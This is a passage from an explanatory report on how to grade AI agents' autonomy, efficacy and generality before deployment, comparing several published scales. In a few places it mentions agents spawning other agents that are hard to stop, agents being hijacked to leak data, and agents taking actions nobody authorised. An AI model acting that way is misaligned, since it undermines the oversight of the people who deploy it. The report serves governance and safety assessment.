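# Evaluating an AI agent's agency and generality before deciding to deploy it

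## What has to be decided when an agent is deployed

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal through a series of actions, using tools such as a web browser, a database or a payment service, without a person telling it each step. Deploying an agent means putting it to use, and *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) counts release to the general public, to chosen customers or only to the developer's own staff as deployment. Before any of these releases, somebody has to assess how independently the agent can act, how wide a range of tasks it can handle, and what testers and earlier users already know about its dangers. Who makes this assessment changes from one stage to the next, and so do the consequences of getting it wrong.

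### From a model to an agent

A company that receives a few hundred invoices a week might buy access to a language model. A clerk pastes in an invoice and asks when payment is due or whether the sums add up. The model returns text, which the clerk reads before making the payment on the bank's website. Later, the company connects the same model to its mailbox, supplier records and bank account, with a standing instruction to pay what the company owes. The system now opens each invoice, looks up the supplier, sends the money and records the result.

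The model's parameters, the numbers set by training, are the same in both arrangements. But when the model misreads an account number, it now sends a payment to a stranger instead of showing a clerk a wrong sentence.

An agent's base model is whichever trained model its builder starts from. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) mostly uses the term more narrowly, for the product of pre-training, the computing-heavy first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, before later stages adapt it to particular uses. The wider sense is more useful for judging agents.

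The scaffold is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this software a "harness" and divides the loop into three steps: gather context, take an action, and observe the outcome. For the invoice system, that means reading the mailbox, sending a payment, checking the bank's reply and starting again. Scaffolds can be quite simple. Chan and colleagues describe AutoGPT, an early scaffold that takes a high-level goal and repeatedly has a language model write some reasoning, a plan, a criticism of the plan and then an action.

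Affordances are the tools, permissions and access that a particular deployment gives the agent, such as access to a specific mailbox and bank account with a spending limit of 500 euros. Two companies can run the same model in the same scaffold and still have very different agents if only one of them sets a spending limit.

An agent is the whole system, including the models it runs on. Chan and colleagues do not count the underlying models as agents, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly distinguishes GPT-5, a model, from ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other components. The distinction matters because customers deploy agents, while much safety testing is done on models.

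### Agency, autonomy and generality

Agency is the degree to which a system pursues complex goals and changes its environment with little direction. The term need not imply a mind. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 widely used agents, uses such terms as shorthand for computational processes and attributes no human-like intention to them. In this sense, the invoice-paying system has some agency and the question-answering system has almost none.

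Autonomy is the part of agency that concerns acting without human direction or approval. Writers often conflate the two. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), a study of how people assign causal responsibility, uses the terms almost interchangeably because its experiments varied autonomy and held the other components of agency fixed. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes them and treats autonomy as the developer's design decision about how far the agent can operate without involving its user. A program that runs calculations in the background without supervision has high autonomy but may change very little in the world. An invoice agent that can move large sums but must stop for a signature each time has more agency and less autonomy than that program.

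*Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025) instead treats autonomy as one of seven capacities of the system, which also include planning and learning. Both views are partly right, because an agent needs some competence to work unattended and someone also has to allow it to do so.

Generality is the breadth of tasks on which a system reaches a stated performance threshold, the minimum result that counts as being able to do the task. The label "general-purpose" doesn't establish how broad that range is. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday culture in the United States but only 12% of questions about Ethiopian culture. An agent can also be much narrower than its base model. The invoice payer would probably fail the generality criterion that Staufer and colleagues set for their index, which requires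 versatility across related tasks, although the model inside it can write poems and debug code.

### Ability, tendency and permission

What a system can do, what it tends to do and what it has permission to do are separate matters, and much confusion about agents comes from mixing them. The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a voluntary code that developers of the most capable models can use to show they comply with the EU's AI Act, lists sources of risk under the similar headings of capabilities, propensities and affordances. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the tendency to "hallucinate", or present false statements as fact, as an example of a propensity.

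For the invoice agent, a question about ability might be whether it could forge a convincing invoice. A question about tendency might be whether it pays a supplier it cannot identify when the deadline is close, and a question about permission might be whether it may send more than 5,000 euros without a signature.

The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* lists autonomy both as a capability ("capabilities to operate autonomously") and as an affordance, in the form of the level of human oversight. Listing both is sensible because a company can give a system more or less autonomy than it can handle.

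An agent's access may allow actions that its instructions don't authorise. If the bank login that pays suppliers also opens the payroll, the agent can reach the payroll regardless of its instructions. A transfer from the payroll would be an out-of-scope action, meaning one that nobody authorised.

A model's tendencies change when its scaffold changes. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a statement by an international group of researchers, agents are often more likely to comply with harmful requests than the same language models running as chatbots. A model's consistently refusing harmful requests in chat is therefore weak evidence that it will refuse them as an agent.

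### The decisions and who takes them

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes a deployment decision as the release of an AI system as a standalone model, an application or a service. This covers the developer's side, but customers also make decisions, and several of the most important choices come before or after a release.

| Decision | Who takes it | What the decision-maker can take back |
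|---|---|---|
| Use inside the developer's company | The developer | Access, at once; the agent's finished work stays in the company's systems |
| Limited release | The developer | Access, customer by customer |
| General release through an app or programming interface | The developer | Access, at a cost to everyone who has come to depend on it |
| Release of model weights | The developer | Nothing, once others hold copies |
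| Putting an agent to work | The customer | The agent's further activity, but not always its past actions |
| Widening its permissions | The customer, or a developer that adds tools | The permissions, but not always what the agent did with them |
| Withdrawal | The developer, the customer or a regulator | The withdrawal itself, except where a regulator has ordered it |

Internal use usually comes first. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) starts from the expectation that companies will use their most advanced future systems internally before anyone else has them. Outsiders are also least able to check the decision to use an agent internally. When a public product misbehaves, users complain and the company often improves it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) finds no such external accountability for internal use, and points out that internal choices shape the systems that later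 reach the public. If an agent writes part of its developer's code, that code remains after the agent's access ends.

Arrangements between limited and general release include gradual release and hosted access. With hosted access, the model stays on the developer's computers and customers reach it over a network, so the developer can restrict it or switch it off. The developer loses that control if it releases the weights (the model's parameters) as files that anyone can download. There is then no central server to shut down, and safeguards in the developer's own product don't apply to copies on other people's machines.

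The customer that puts an agent to work is a deployer, which Chan and colleagues define as whoever operates the system and serves it to users. The developer of the agent and the developer of its base model may be two other companies. The companion report on agents in *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) divides up the work of limiting an agent's permissions. Agent developers should scope permissions to the current task and build in checks before the agent uses a tool. Deployers should fit the limits to their own circumstances and require fresh authorisation for anything outside them. Cloud platforms should supply isolated environments for the agent to run in. These measures follow the principle of least privilege, which means giving the agent only the access that its present task needs. This is sound advice, but customers often have to follow it without knowing much about the agent's safety.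 Only four of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues examined came with safety evaluations of the agent itself.

Widening an agent's permissions is the easiest of these decisions to make without noticing, because it takes only a changed setting and no launch. Developers that sign the EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* commit to revising their report on a model when they have reasonable grounds to think that the case for accepting its risks no longer holds. Access to additional tools is one of the grounds the code lists. If the developer makes such a change deliberately, it has to finish the new assessment before the changed model goes on the market. The code binds only the model developers that sign it, so it doesn't require a customer to reassess the risks before connecting its agent to a second bank account.

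Regulators in some places can force a withdrawal. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), from 2 August 2026 the European Commission's enforcement actions may include model recalls.

Reversing the decision to deploy an agent does not undo what the agent has already done. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that emergency kill-switches and rollbacks might not work on agents, and that some consequential actions may be impossible to reverse. Stopping the agent can also be hard. Chan and colleagues note that an agent may start other agents to do parts of its task, and that, as of 2024, no method existed for determining when it had done so. A customer who closes one account could therefore leave several processes running.

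### Why agency and generality weigh on the decision

Agency matters because it removes points at which a person could catch an error. In the question-answering arrangement, the clerk reads the model's reply, types in the payment and confirms it with the bank, and so has three chances to notice a wrong account number. An agent that drafts payments for approval leaves one chance, and one that pays by itself leaves none until somebody reads the bank statement. If that agent misreads one invoice in a hundred and processes 300 overnight, it will have made three wrong payments by morning, on average. Staufer and colleagues note that chatbots often cause harm when a person acts on their output, while agents can cause it directly.

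Besides speed, another problem is that an agent's biases can be hard to detect. Chan and colleagues imagine an agent that screens job applicants, interviews them, makes the hiring decision and then analyses how the recruits perform. A bias in such an agent might stay hidden for years because a manager would judge the agent by figures it produced itself.

Restoring human approval is probably right for large or irreversible actions, but a person who approves 300 payments in an hour is not seriously reviewing them. Oversight also takes time and money, which *Regulating AI Agents* sees as undermining the main reason for using an agent, its ability to work autonomously. Each approval that a company removes makes the agent more useful but its mistakes harder to intercept, and much of the disagreement about deployment is over this tradeoff.

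Generality matters for a different reason. The more kinds of task an agent accepts, the more uses it has that nobody tested. A tester can give the invoice-paying agent every common type of invoice, including some fraudulent ones, and see what it does with each, but no one can do the same for an agent that accepts any office task. Even counting only pairs of tools, an agent with three tools has three combinations to test, and one with twenty has 190. Tests before release also miss the changes users make later, when they train the model further or connect it to new services.

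Test results can make an agent look more or less capable than it is. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", in which systems perform worse in real conditions than in controlled ones, so tests overstate how useful an agent will be. Performance also depends on the examples and prompts a tester chooses, so a low score may reflect those choices rather than the agent's limits. This makes it difficult to prove that a system *cannot* do something dangerous.

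Generality can also prevent some errors. A narrow agent that meets a credit note for the first time may pay it as though it were a bill, where a more general one might recognise it. High agency with high generality is still the worst combination, because a general agent put to an untested use can take an action, whereas a chatbot only produces text for a person to read.

### The evidence to draw on

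No instrument reads off agency or generality directly. Six kinds of evidence bear on the decision:

- Graded scales: how much agency does the system have, and in which respects? The grades for autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality together form its agentic profile.
- Tests against performance thresholds: on how wide a range of tasks does it do well enough?
- Measurements of unattended work, and records of use: how long can it go on alone before it fails, and how long do people in fact leave it alone?
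- Earlier dangerous-capability and alignment evaluations: is the model able to do something that could cause severe harm, and does it tend to act against the limits set for it?
- Incident reports: what has already gone wrong with this agent, or with similar ones, outside the laboratory?
- Facts about the base model and its variants: which earlier findings carry over to this agent, and which did later training or a new scaffold invalidate?

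Developers' safety policies, and in some places the law, determine how a score on any of these evaluations affects the decision to release an agent, and the score alone does not permit release.

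## Scales that grade how agentic a system is

An invoice-paying system and a self-driving car are both agents, but they need very different safeguards. For someone deciding what to let a system do, how agentic it is matters more than whether it counts as an agent. Researchers have therefore proposed scales that grade agency, usually along several dimensions.

Bent (2025), in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, traces the current approach partly to two papers from 2023. Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues at OpenAI used "agenticness" to mean the degree to which a system can "adaptably achieve complex goals in complex environments with limited direct supervision". Its four components are the complexity of the goals, the complexity of the environment, adaptability and independent execution. Chan, Salganik and colleagues also proposed four characteristics,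 including how directly a system affects the world and how far ahead it plans. Bent treats directness of impact as roughly the same thing as independent execution. But a research agent may work unsupervised for hours and then only give a person a report, so a system can execute tasks independently while having little direct impact.

### Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's four dimensions

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) has the fullest framework written with governance in mind. The paper compares seven computer science definitions of an AI agent and settles on four properties: autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. Efficacy is an agent's ability to perceive its environment and causally affect it.

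*Nature* published a version of the paper in August 2026 as *Agentic profiles for effective AI governance*. The four dimensions are unchanged in its abstract, which The Living Library reproduces, but the claim made for them is slightly stronger: "guidance for effective AI governance" instead of the 2025 abstract's "opportunity to develop governance approaches".

Each dimension has grades from 0 to 5. For autonomy, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapted the levels that the Society of Automotive Engineers uses for self-driving cars. The "principal" in the table is whoever directs the agent, usually a person or a group of people.

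| Grade | Autonomy (A) | Goal complexity (GC) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Acts only as the principal dictates | Pursues no goal, and so is not an agent |
| 1 | Automates one task; the principal directly oversees the rest | Pursues one goal fairly directly |
| 2 | Automates a range of tasks; the principal must stay ready to take over | Pursues one goal through a more complex series of actions |
| 3 | Does most tasks alone, but needs the principal's input on critical decisions | Breaks a complex goal into subgoals and pursues them fairly directly |
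| 4 | Does all tasks alone in certain circumstances; the principal oversees it in others | Balances and orders many subgoals, some of them difficult in themselves |
| 5 | Does all tasks without oversight or control | Also generates its own goals and interprets vague ones |

Goals become more complex with more steps and choices, and with more things for the agent to balance. Choosing the right interest rate for a national economy is a more complex goal than turning off a light. A search drone that must cover as much ground as possible while saving energy and avoiding hazards has a more complex goal than one that only has to cover the ground.

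Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest several ways to measure goal complexity. One is the length of the plan a task requires, judged against the effort a person would need. Another is the length of the shortest possible description of the goal and the conditions for achieving it. Plan length seems more promising, because a goal such as "cure Alzheimer's disease" can be short to describe but very hard to achieve.

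The generality scale runs from mastery of a single task to the full range of human cognitive tasks.

Grading efficacy requires judging how much the agent can change in its environment and what kind of environment it is. A simulated environment, such as a game, has controlled boundaries and can often be reset. In a mediated environment, the agent can influence the outside world only through people. In a physical environment, it can act on tangible objects without a person's help, and the changes last.

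| Causal impact | Simulated | Mediated | Physical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive | E.3 | E.4 | E.5 |
| Intermediate | E.2 | E.3 | E.4 |
| Constrained | E.1 | E.2 | E.3 |
| Observation only | E.0 | E.0 | E.0 |

An agent has constrained impact if it has few actions available or if those actions have small, local and temporary effects. Its impact is intermediate if it can make substantial and lasting changes, and comprehensive if it comes close to controlling the whole environment. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe the grades as heuristics for use in advance, and say that a precise assessment would require examining the particular system and sector.

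They also mention a possible numerical measure called empowerment, which is an agent's capacity to influence what it will later sense. On a scale from 0 to 1, they would call an agent constrained below 0.33 and comprehensive from 0.67. Empowerment is a poor measure of potential harm because an agent that sends a large payment to the wrong account and never looks at the account again has hardly changed its own future inputs.

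The strongest part of the framework is that it matches each dimension to a different kind of oversight. Autonomy determines how closely people should watch the agent. Periodic review may be enough at A.1, while an agent at A.4 may need continuous monitoring and a way for people to override it. Efficacy determines how strong the other safety measures should be, from basic controls for an agent inside a simulation to a full impact assessment for a robot or a system that runs critical infrastructure.

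An agent's work is harder to check when its goals are more complex. A tester can compare an agent's document summaries with ones people wrote, but a plan that takes months and involves trade-offs between several values is much harder to judge. For agents with complex goals, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel recommend methods that help people evaluate work they couldn't assess unaided, and methods that examine the model's internal reasoning. An agent's generality determines whether rules for one sector are enough. A company could not tell from a single risk score which of these measures to strengthen.

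### The profiles of four systems

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel worked out agentic profiles for AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go; ChatGPT-3.5 as a plain chatbot; Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 Anthropic model, with tools such as browser control; and Waymo's self-driving car.

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | A.4 | E.4 | GC.4 | G.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | A.3 | E.3 | GC.4 | G.3 |
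| ChatGPT-3.5 | A.2 | E.2 | GC.3 | G.3 |
| AlphaGo | A.3 | E.1 | GC.2 | G.1 |

The profiles differ in which grades are high, as well as in how high the grades are. Waymo's car has the highest grades for autonomy and efficacy, because it drives through real traffic without a human driver and its actions are often irreversible, but it can only drive. ChatGPT-3.5 handles many more kinds of task, but a person has to read its answer and act on it before anything happens in the world.

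Some of the grades are open to argument. AlphaGo gets A.3 because people start and end its games and deal with technical problems. But during a game it chooses every move alone, which fits A.4 at least as well. Its efficacy is E.1 because it can't change the rules of Go, but a rater who looked at its control over what happens on the board might call its impact comprehensive, which would make it E.3.

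ChatGPT-3.5's grade for goal complexity, GC.3, is odder because it requires an agent to break a complex goal into subgoals, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel write that the chatbot lacks the kind of reasoning used to break complex requests into subtasks. They seem to have given it GC.3 for responding sensibly to complicated requests, which is a different ability.

### From advice to write access

To explain efficacy, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel contrast a financial adviser that can only recommend trades with one that can execute trades worth millions of dollars. The invoice company could make a similar change in four steps while using the same model throughout:

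1. The model answers a clerk's questions about invoices.
2. It drafts payments, and the clerk approves each one.
3. It pays bills of up to 500 euros by itself.
4. It pays bills of any size and edits the supplier records.

The first two arrangements are clearly mediated, because no money moves until a person acts. The model can take few actions, so its impact is constrained and its grade is E.2, the same as ChatGPT-3.5's.

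When the model starts paying bills by itself, none of the columns fits. The environment isn't simulated, because the money is real, and it isn't mediated, because nobody stands between the agent and the payment. The physical column is for agents that handle tangible objects, and a bank balance isn't one. A rater therefore has to choose the less bad of two columns, and the choice makes a large difference.

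| Arrangement | Grade if direct software action counts as mediated | Grade if it counts as physical |
|---|---|---|
| Answers questions | E.2 | E.2 |
| Drafts payments for approval | E.2 | E.2 |
| Pays up to 500 euros alone | E.2 | E.3 |
| Pays any sum and edits records | E.3 | E.4 |

If software counts as mediated, giving the model write access to the bank account doesn't change its grade. If it counts as physical, the final arrangement gets the same efficacy grade as a self-driving car. The same difficulty arises with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade E.3 because it acts mainly through a mediated environment but can also affect the world more directly by calling other software. This is a serious gap, since agents that act directly through software are now the norm.

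The trouble comes from the column headings, which mix whether a person stands between the system and its environment with whether the effect is tangible. The criteria behind the headings are better. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel distinguish environments by how long changes last, whether they can be reversed and how they affect others. By these criteria, a bank transfer belongs near the physical column because nobody can reset the bank to get the money back, while an edit to a document with a full version history belongs nearer to the simulated one. A rater would do better to apply these criteria directly and write down the reasons.

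Another problem is that the dimensions overlap, so one change can raise an agent's rating on two of them. When the company stops requiring the clerk's approval, the agent's autonomy rises. If software counts as physical, its efficacy rises too, even though its connection to the bank hasn't changed.

The example does support Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's point that a profile belongs to a particular deployment rather than a base model. New tools can raise efficacy, better reasoning can raise autonomy and goal complexity, and memory lets an agent pursue goals for longer. Putting an agent into a service with hundreds of millions of users also raises its efficacy sharply, even if the agent itself doesn't change. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel therefore recommend regular reappraisal.

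### Autonomy as a design choice

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, by Feng, McDonald and Zhang, grades only autonomy, and does so by the role left to the user.

| Level | User's role | Who does what | How the user can intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | The user plans and decides; the agent helps on request | Controls the whole workflow |
| L2 | Collaborator | Both plan, divide up the tasks and work in parallel | Edits the agent's work or takes it over |
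| L3 | Consultant | The agent plans and acts, and asks for advice and preferences | Gives feedback, pauses the agent or requests changes |
| L4 | Approver | The agent works alone until it is stuck or reaches a consequential action | Approves, refuses or supplies a password |
| L5 | Observer | The agent makes every decision | Reads the logs and can use an emergency off-switch |

To show that these levels don't depend on capability, Feng and his co-authors describe one agent at all five. The model, tools, computer and request stay the same throughout. The user wants help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022. At L1, the user does the research while the agent suggests search terms and summarises reports. At L2, the user might hand over the reading but keep the data analysis. At L3, the agent submits a plan and revises it after the user comments. At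 L4, the agent displays its plan for information only and asks for help when a database requires a login. At L5, the user receives a finished report.

This is a thought experiment, but a convincing one. A company that gets a more capable model doesn't have to give it more independence. The company can keep an agent at L1 for high-stakes work that needs expert judgement and use L4 for large numbers of small decisions, where an occasional error does little harm.

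Still, capability and autonomy are not fully separable, because an agent's competence helps determine how autonomous it is in practice. An L4 agent should ask for approval before taking consequential actions, so it has to recognise which actions those are. Feng and his co-authors list this as an open question. If the invoice agent treats a change to a supplier's bank details as routine, it will make the change without asking, and so act more autonomously than its designer intended.

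People can also raise the actual level. For example, a user who approves everything without reading it is effectively an observer, even if their assigned role is approver.

A low level of autonomy is also weak evidence of safety. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* gives the example of an L5 agent that passes a test of earning money by itself and an L4 agent that fails it because nobody is there to approve a step. If a single click would let the L4 agent succeed, the two pose similar risks. Testing an agent alone can therefore make it look less dangerous than it would be with a cooperative user, so Feng and his co-authors propose measuring the least user involvement an agent needs to pass a set of tasks, and having outside bodies certify the result.

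Anyone who quotes a level of autonomy also needs to name the scale, because a buyer can learn very little from "level 3 autonomy" alone. Lassiter and Bent (2026) compare several scales in *Defining AI Agents*, and the labels conflict. The "consultant" is the user at level 3 of Feng's scale, but the AI at level 2 of a scale by Morris and colleagues, which names the AI's role instead. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, uses four levels, from a system that only makes recommendations to one that acts without any human involvement.

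### Bent's dimensions of agenticness

Bent grades only systems that pass an entry test. To count as an agent, a system must have a measurable and lasting effect on its environment, pursue goals by planning in several steps, and keep track of the state of its environment between interactions. Simple chatbots fail, so ChatGPT-3.5 would probably get no grades. Language models with tools are borderline, because two systems with similar designs can fall on opposite sides depending on details of how their developers built and deployed them.

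A system that passes is then placed at a threshold, intermediate or advanced level on each of five dimensions:

- environmental interaction, or how well it perceives and manipulates its surroundings;
- goal-directed behaviour;
- temporal coherence, meaning consistent operation over time with the help of memory;
- learning and adaptation;
- autonomy.

A standard robot vacuum cleaner, for instance, is at the threshold level for environmental interaction and goals. It reaches the intermediate level for temporal coherence because it stores maps. It is also intermediate for autonomy because it can clean for a long time and return to its charger when its battery runs low. Learning is its weakest dimension because the vacuum doesn't improve with experience.

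Memory and learning are useful additions to Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's list. An agent that keeps learning after its release can drift from the system that testers examined, and a company would want to know that before relying on the test results. But Bent's scale grades how sophisticated an agent's interaction with its environment is, not how much damage the agent could do. A payment script with a few fixed rules would get low grades throughout, even though it could do a great deal of damage if it had access to the company's main account.

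Bent also means something different by autonomy, and emphasizes how well a system copes with errors and unexpected situations. An advanced system can work out how to recover from a failure it hasn't encountered before. On Feng's scale, a high level means only that the user has little part in the work. "High autonomy" can therefore describe a competent agent or an unsupervised one, and a careless reader may mistake evidence that an agent is unsupervised for evidence that it is competent.

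Lassiter and Bent try to make the five dimensions more rigorous by collecting measures for each. One is the Tool Dexterity Index, which gives an agent 1 point for using the best tool, −1 for misusing a tool and −0.5 for ignoring a better one, then divides the total by the number of opportunities to use tools. An agent that uses the best tool in 14 of 20 opportunities, ignores a better one in four and misuses a tool in two scores (14 − 2 − 2) / 20 = 0.5. An agent that uses the best tool 15 times and misuses a tool five times also scores 0.5. The second agent is much worse for a deployment in which each misuse sends money to the wrong place.

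The compendium also includes the human intervention rate, the share of tasks in which a supervisor had to step in. A low rate may mean that the agent made few mistakes or that the supervisor missed them. Such metrics can inform a grade, but Lassiter and Bent give no rule for converting them into Bent's three levels. They also object that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade generality by "mastery" of tasks without defining mastery. The same objection applies to several of the other scales, which don't define terms such as a "critical" decision or a "substantial" change.

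*Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) defines agency by how rigid a system's preferences are, how independently it operates and how persistent its goals are. It proposes measuring and controlling these properties through representation engineering, a set of techniques for reading and altering a model's internal activity. It also proposes that regulators set limits on agency. If such measurements worked, they would depend less on a rater's opinion. But a deployer would need to know more than these measurements provide, because the invoice model has the same internal workings whether its spending limit is 500 euros or 5 million.

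### What the grades can support

All of these scales are ordinal, so they rank systems but don't measure how far apart they are. E.4 is higher than E.2 but doesn't represent twice the efficacy, and the step from A.1 to A.2 may not be the same size as the step from A.4 to A.5.

Averaging the four grades is a mistake, even though they are numbered from 0 to 5. The scales are ordinal, so they don't fix the size of the steps between grades, and the overall ranking depends on an arbitrary choice of points for each grade. Adding up the grades as numbered gives Waymo 14 points and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 13, so Waymo seems slightly more agentic. If the generality grades G.1, G.2 and G.3 counted as 1, 2 and 5 points instead, every system would keep its place on the generality scale, but Claude would have 15 points and Waymo still 14.

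Claude 3.5 Sonnet's grades are higher than ChatGPT-3.5's on three of the four dimensions and equal on the fourth, so it ranks as more agentic however the steps on each scale are spaced. By the same reasoning, Claude and Waymo both rank above AlphaGo. The other three pairs can't be ranked. For example, Waymo has more autonomy and efficacy than Claude but less generality, so which of the two is more dangerous depends on whether the concern is a collision or unforeseen misuse.

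The efficacy matrix breaks this rule. In the three rows for agents that can act on their environment, the grade rises by one for each increase in impact and by one for each move to a more consequential environment, so the two count equally. As a result, complete control of a simulation and a constrained effect on the physical world are both graded E.3. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel accept that the weights may need adjusting, and suggest adding the speed, scale and reversibility of an agent's actions.

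The grades also depend on who assigns them. If two careful raters can grade the same agent differently, a rule such as "continuous monitoring from A.4 upwards" will treat identical systems differently, and developers will have an incentive to choose the more lenient rater. AlphaGo's debatable A.3 and the missing software column suggest that disagreements of a full grade would be common. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel acknowledge that choosing and validating measures for each dimension remains a major task. Until that is done, a company could at least have two people grade an agent separately from the same documents and then examine why their grades differ, since the reason will often be more informative than either grade.

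A profile is most useful as an organised description of an agent. It can show that the agent needs a closer look, or that a new permission has made it a different kind of system, but it can't show that the agent is safe.

### The case against full autonomy

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, use a scale to argue for a limit on autonomy. The scale ranks systems by how much control the model has over the running of a program. At the lowest level, the program only displays the model's output. At successive levels above that, the model chooses between two paths in the program, chooses which tool to run and with what inputs, and decides whether to take another step. At the highest level, it writes and runs new code.

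Each step up the scale transfers some control from people to the system, and Mitchell and colleagues argue that the risks to people grow with every transfer. They examined how rising autonomy affects a list of values, including accuracy, consistency, efficiency, privacy and safety. Language models make errors at every level of autonomy. A model that chooses tools can choose the wrong one, and in a process with many steps one mistake can cause others. If its errors are independent, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete 50 steps without a mistake only about 60% of the time.

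A malicious outsider might also hijack an agent and have it leak confidential information, use that information to damage the user's finances or reputation, and find more people to attack.

Mitchell and colleagues accept that more autonomous agents can be more helpful and efficient. But they see no separate philosophical reason to value agency in a machine, because AI systems are not known to have the beliefs and desires on which most accounts of agency rest. They conclude that semi-autonomous systems, over which people keep some control, offer a better balance of risk and benefit. They also argue that developers should not build systems that are free to write and execute their own code beyond predefined limits, because such systems could override human control altogether.

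The argument is an ethical analysis of products and earlier research, and it doesn't measure how much harm occurs at each level. Risk plausibly rises with autonomy, but not necessarily steadily. An agent may correct its own mistakes, and human control reduces risk only if the person is paying attention.

The definition of full autonomy is a bigger weakness. In the table of levels, a system reaches the top if it creates and executes new code, so a coding assistant qualifies even if it runs the code in a sealed test environment. In the text, the code must also go beyond predefined constraints, which would exclude the same assistant. An agent that can move unlimited sums of money but can't write code stays below the top level. Lassiter and Bent wrote in 2026 that fully autonomous agents were not yet in operation, which can be true only under a stricter definition than the table's.

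Other researchers who grade autonomy agree with much of the conclusion but allow exceptions. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel consider full autonomy undesirable unless the system's effects are wholly contained, its capabilities are limited and it is reliably aligned with what people want. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* says the risks of L5 agents may outweigh the benefits in most cases. It says careful development could still be justified in a closed environment, or where human intervention demonstrably worsens the results, for example because the information is too complex for the user to follow.

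The exception for closed environments is reasonable as long as the containment holds, but it applies mainly to research, because an agent that pays suppliers or answers customers has to reach the outside world. The exception for complex work is harder to accept. Users who can't follow what the agent is doing often can't tell when something has gone wrong, so they may not know when to switch it off. Better average results would not be enough to justify this exception where a single failure could be severe.

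Mitchell and colleagues' argument is therefore stronger against deploying fully autonomous agents with open-ended access than against developing them at all. It also supports a rule that no agent should be able to rewrite or switch off the controls people use to stop it, which can be applied without deciding where full autonomy begins.

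## Measuring generality against performance thresholds

Generality is the easiest part of an agentic profile to quantify, because a tester can list tasks, set a pass mark for each and count how many the agent passes. *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper on levels of artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined generality this way. AGI is a loose name for AI that is at least as capable as a person at most tasks. This definition of generality leaves open which tasks to count, where to set the pass marks and how much weight to give each task. Any of these choices can change which of two agents looks more general.

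### Performance levels and grades of breadth

Morris and colleagues rate a system's performance from 0 to 5 and separately classify the system as narrow or general. A narrow system has a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, while a general one handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including metacognitive ones such as learning a new skill.

| Level | Minimum performance | A narrow system at this level |
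|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | A calculator program |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs |
| 2: Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri |
| 3: Expert | 90th percentile | The grammar checker Grammarly |
| 4: Exceptional | 99th percentile | AlphaGo |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins |

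A general system's rating is the level it reaches on most cognitive tasks, even if it does better on some. In a September 2023 paper, Morris and colleagues considered ChatGPT and similar models competent at short essays and simple programming but only emerging at most tasks, so they rated them as emerging overall. Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, notes that the paper's 2025 update still listed no general system as competent. That assessment predates the models of 2026, so it is weak evidence of their level.

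The percentiles compare a system with adults who have the relevant skill, so a test of English writing counts only people who are literate and fluent in English. This suits an employer, who would hire a trained bookkeeper to do the books. But a high percentile doesn't establish that the work is good enough. If most skilled clerks miss a well-forged invoice, an agent can outperform most of them and still pay the invoice. For payments, a deployer would do better to set an absolute threshold, such as no more than one wrong payment in 10,000.

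Morris and colleagues don't specify the tasks or the share of them that a system must pass. They expect the share to be very high but below 100%, since individual people are also bad at some things. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), an assessment of ways to define AGI, credits the levels with making generality an explicit axis. It also finds that the link between percentiles and levels needs more detail, and that there is no set procedure for revising the benchmarks. The missing procedure is a weakness because the company behind the scale also builds systems that people will want to rate on it.

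Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object to dividing systems into narrow and general ones. Generality comes in degrees, they argue, and anyone forecasting an agent's impact needs to know how general it is. They use six grades instead:

| Grade | What the agent can do |
|---|---|
| G.0 | No task in any domain |
| G.1 | One specific task, with no transfer even to closely related domains |
| G.2 | A closely related set of tasks, such as board games |
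| G.3 | Tasks in several domains that need different cognitive abilities |
| G.4 | Tasks in most human cognitive domains |
| G.5 | The entire range of human cognitive tasks |

The objection is a fair criticism of the two columns that Morris and colleagues use, but less so of their definition, because a range of tasks can be wide or narrow. The G scale is still coarse in the middle. An agent that works in three domains and one that works in just under half of all domains would both be graded G.3, as are ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools.

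### The share of tasks above a threshold

A coverage score is a finer measure. It is the weighted share of tasks on which a system performs at or above a threshold:

G(t) = w₁·c₁(t) + w₂·c₂(t) + … + wₙ·cₙ(t)

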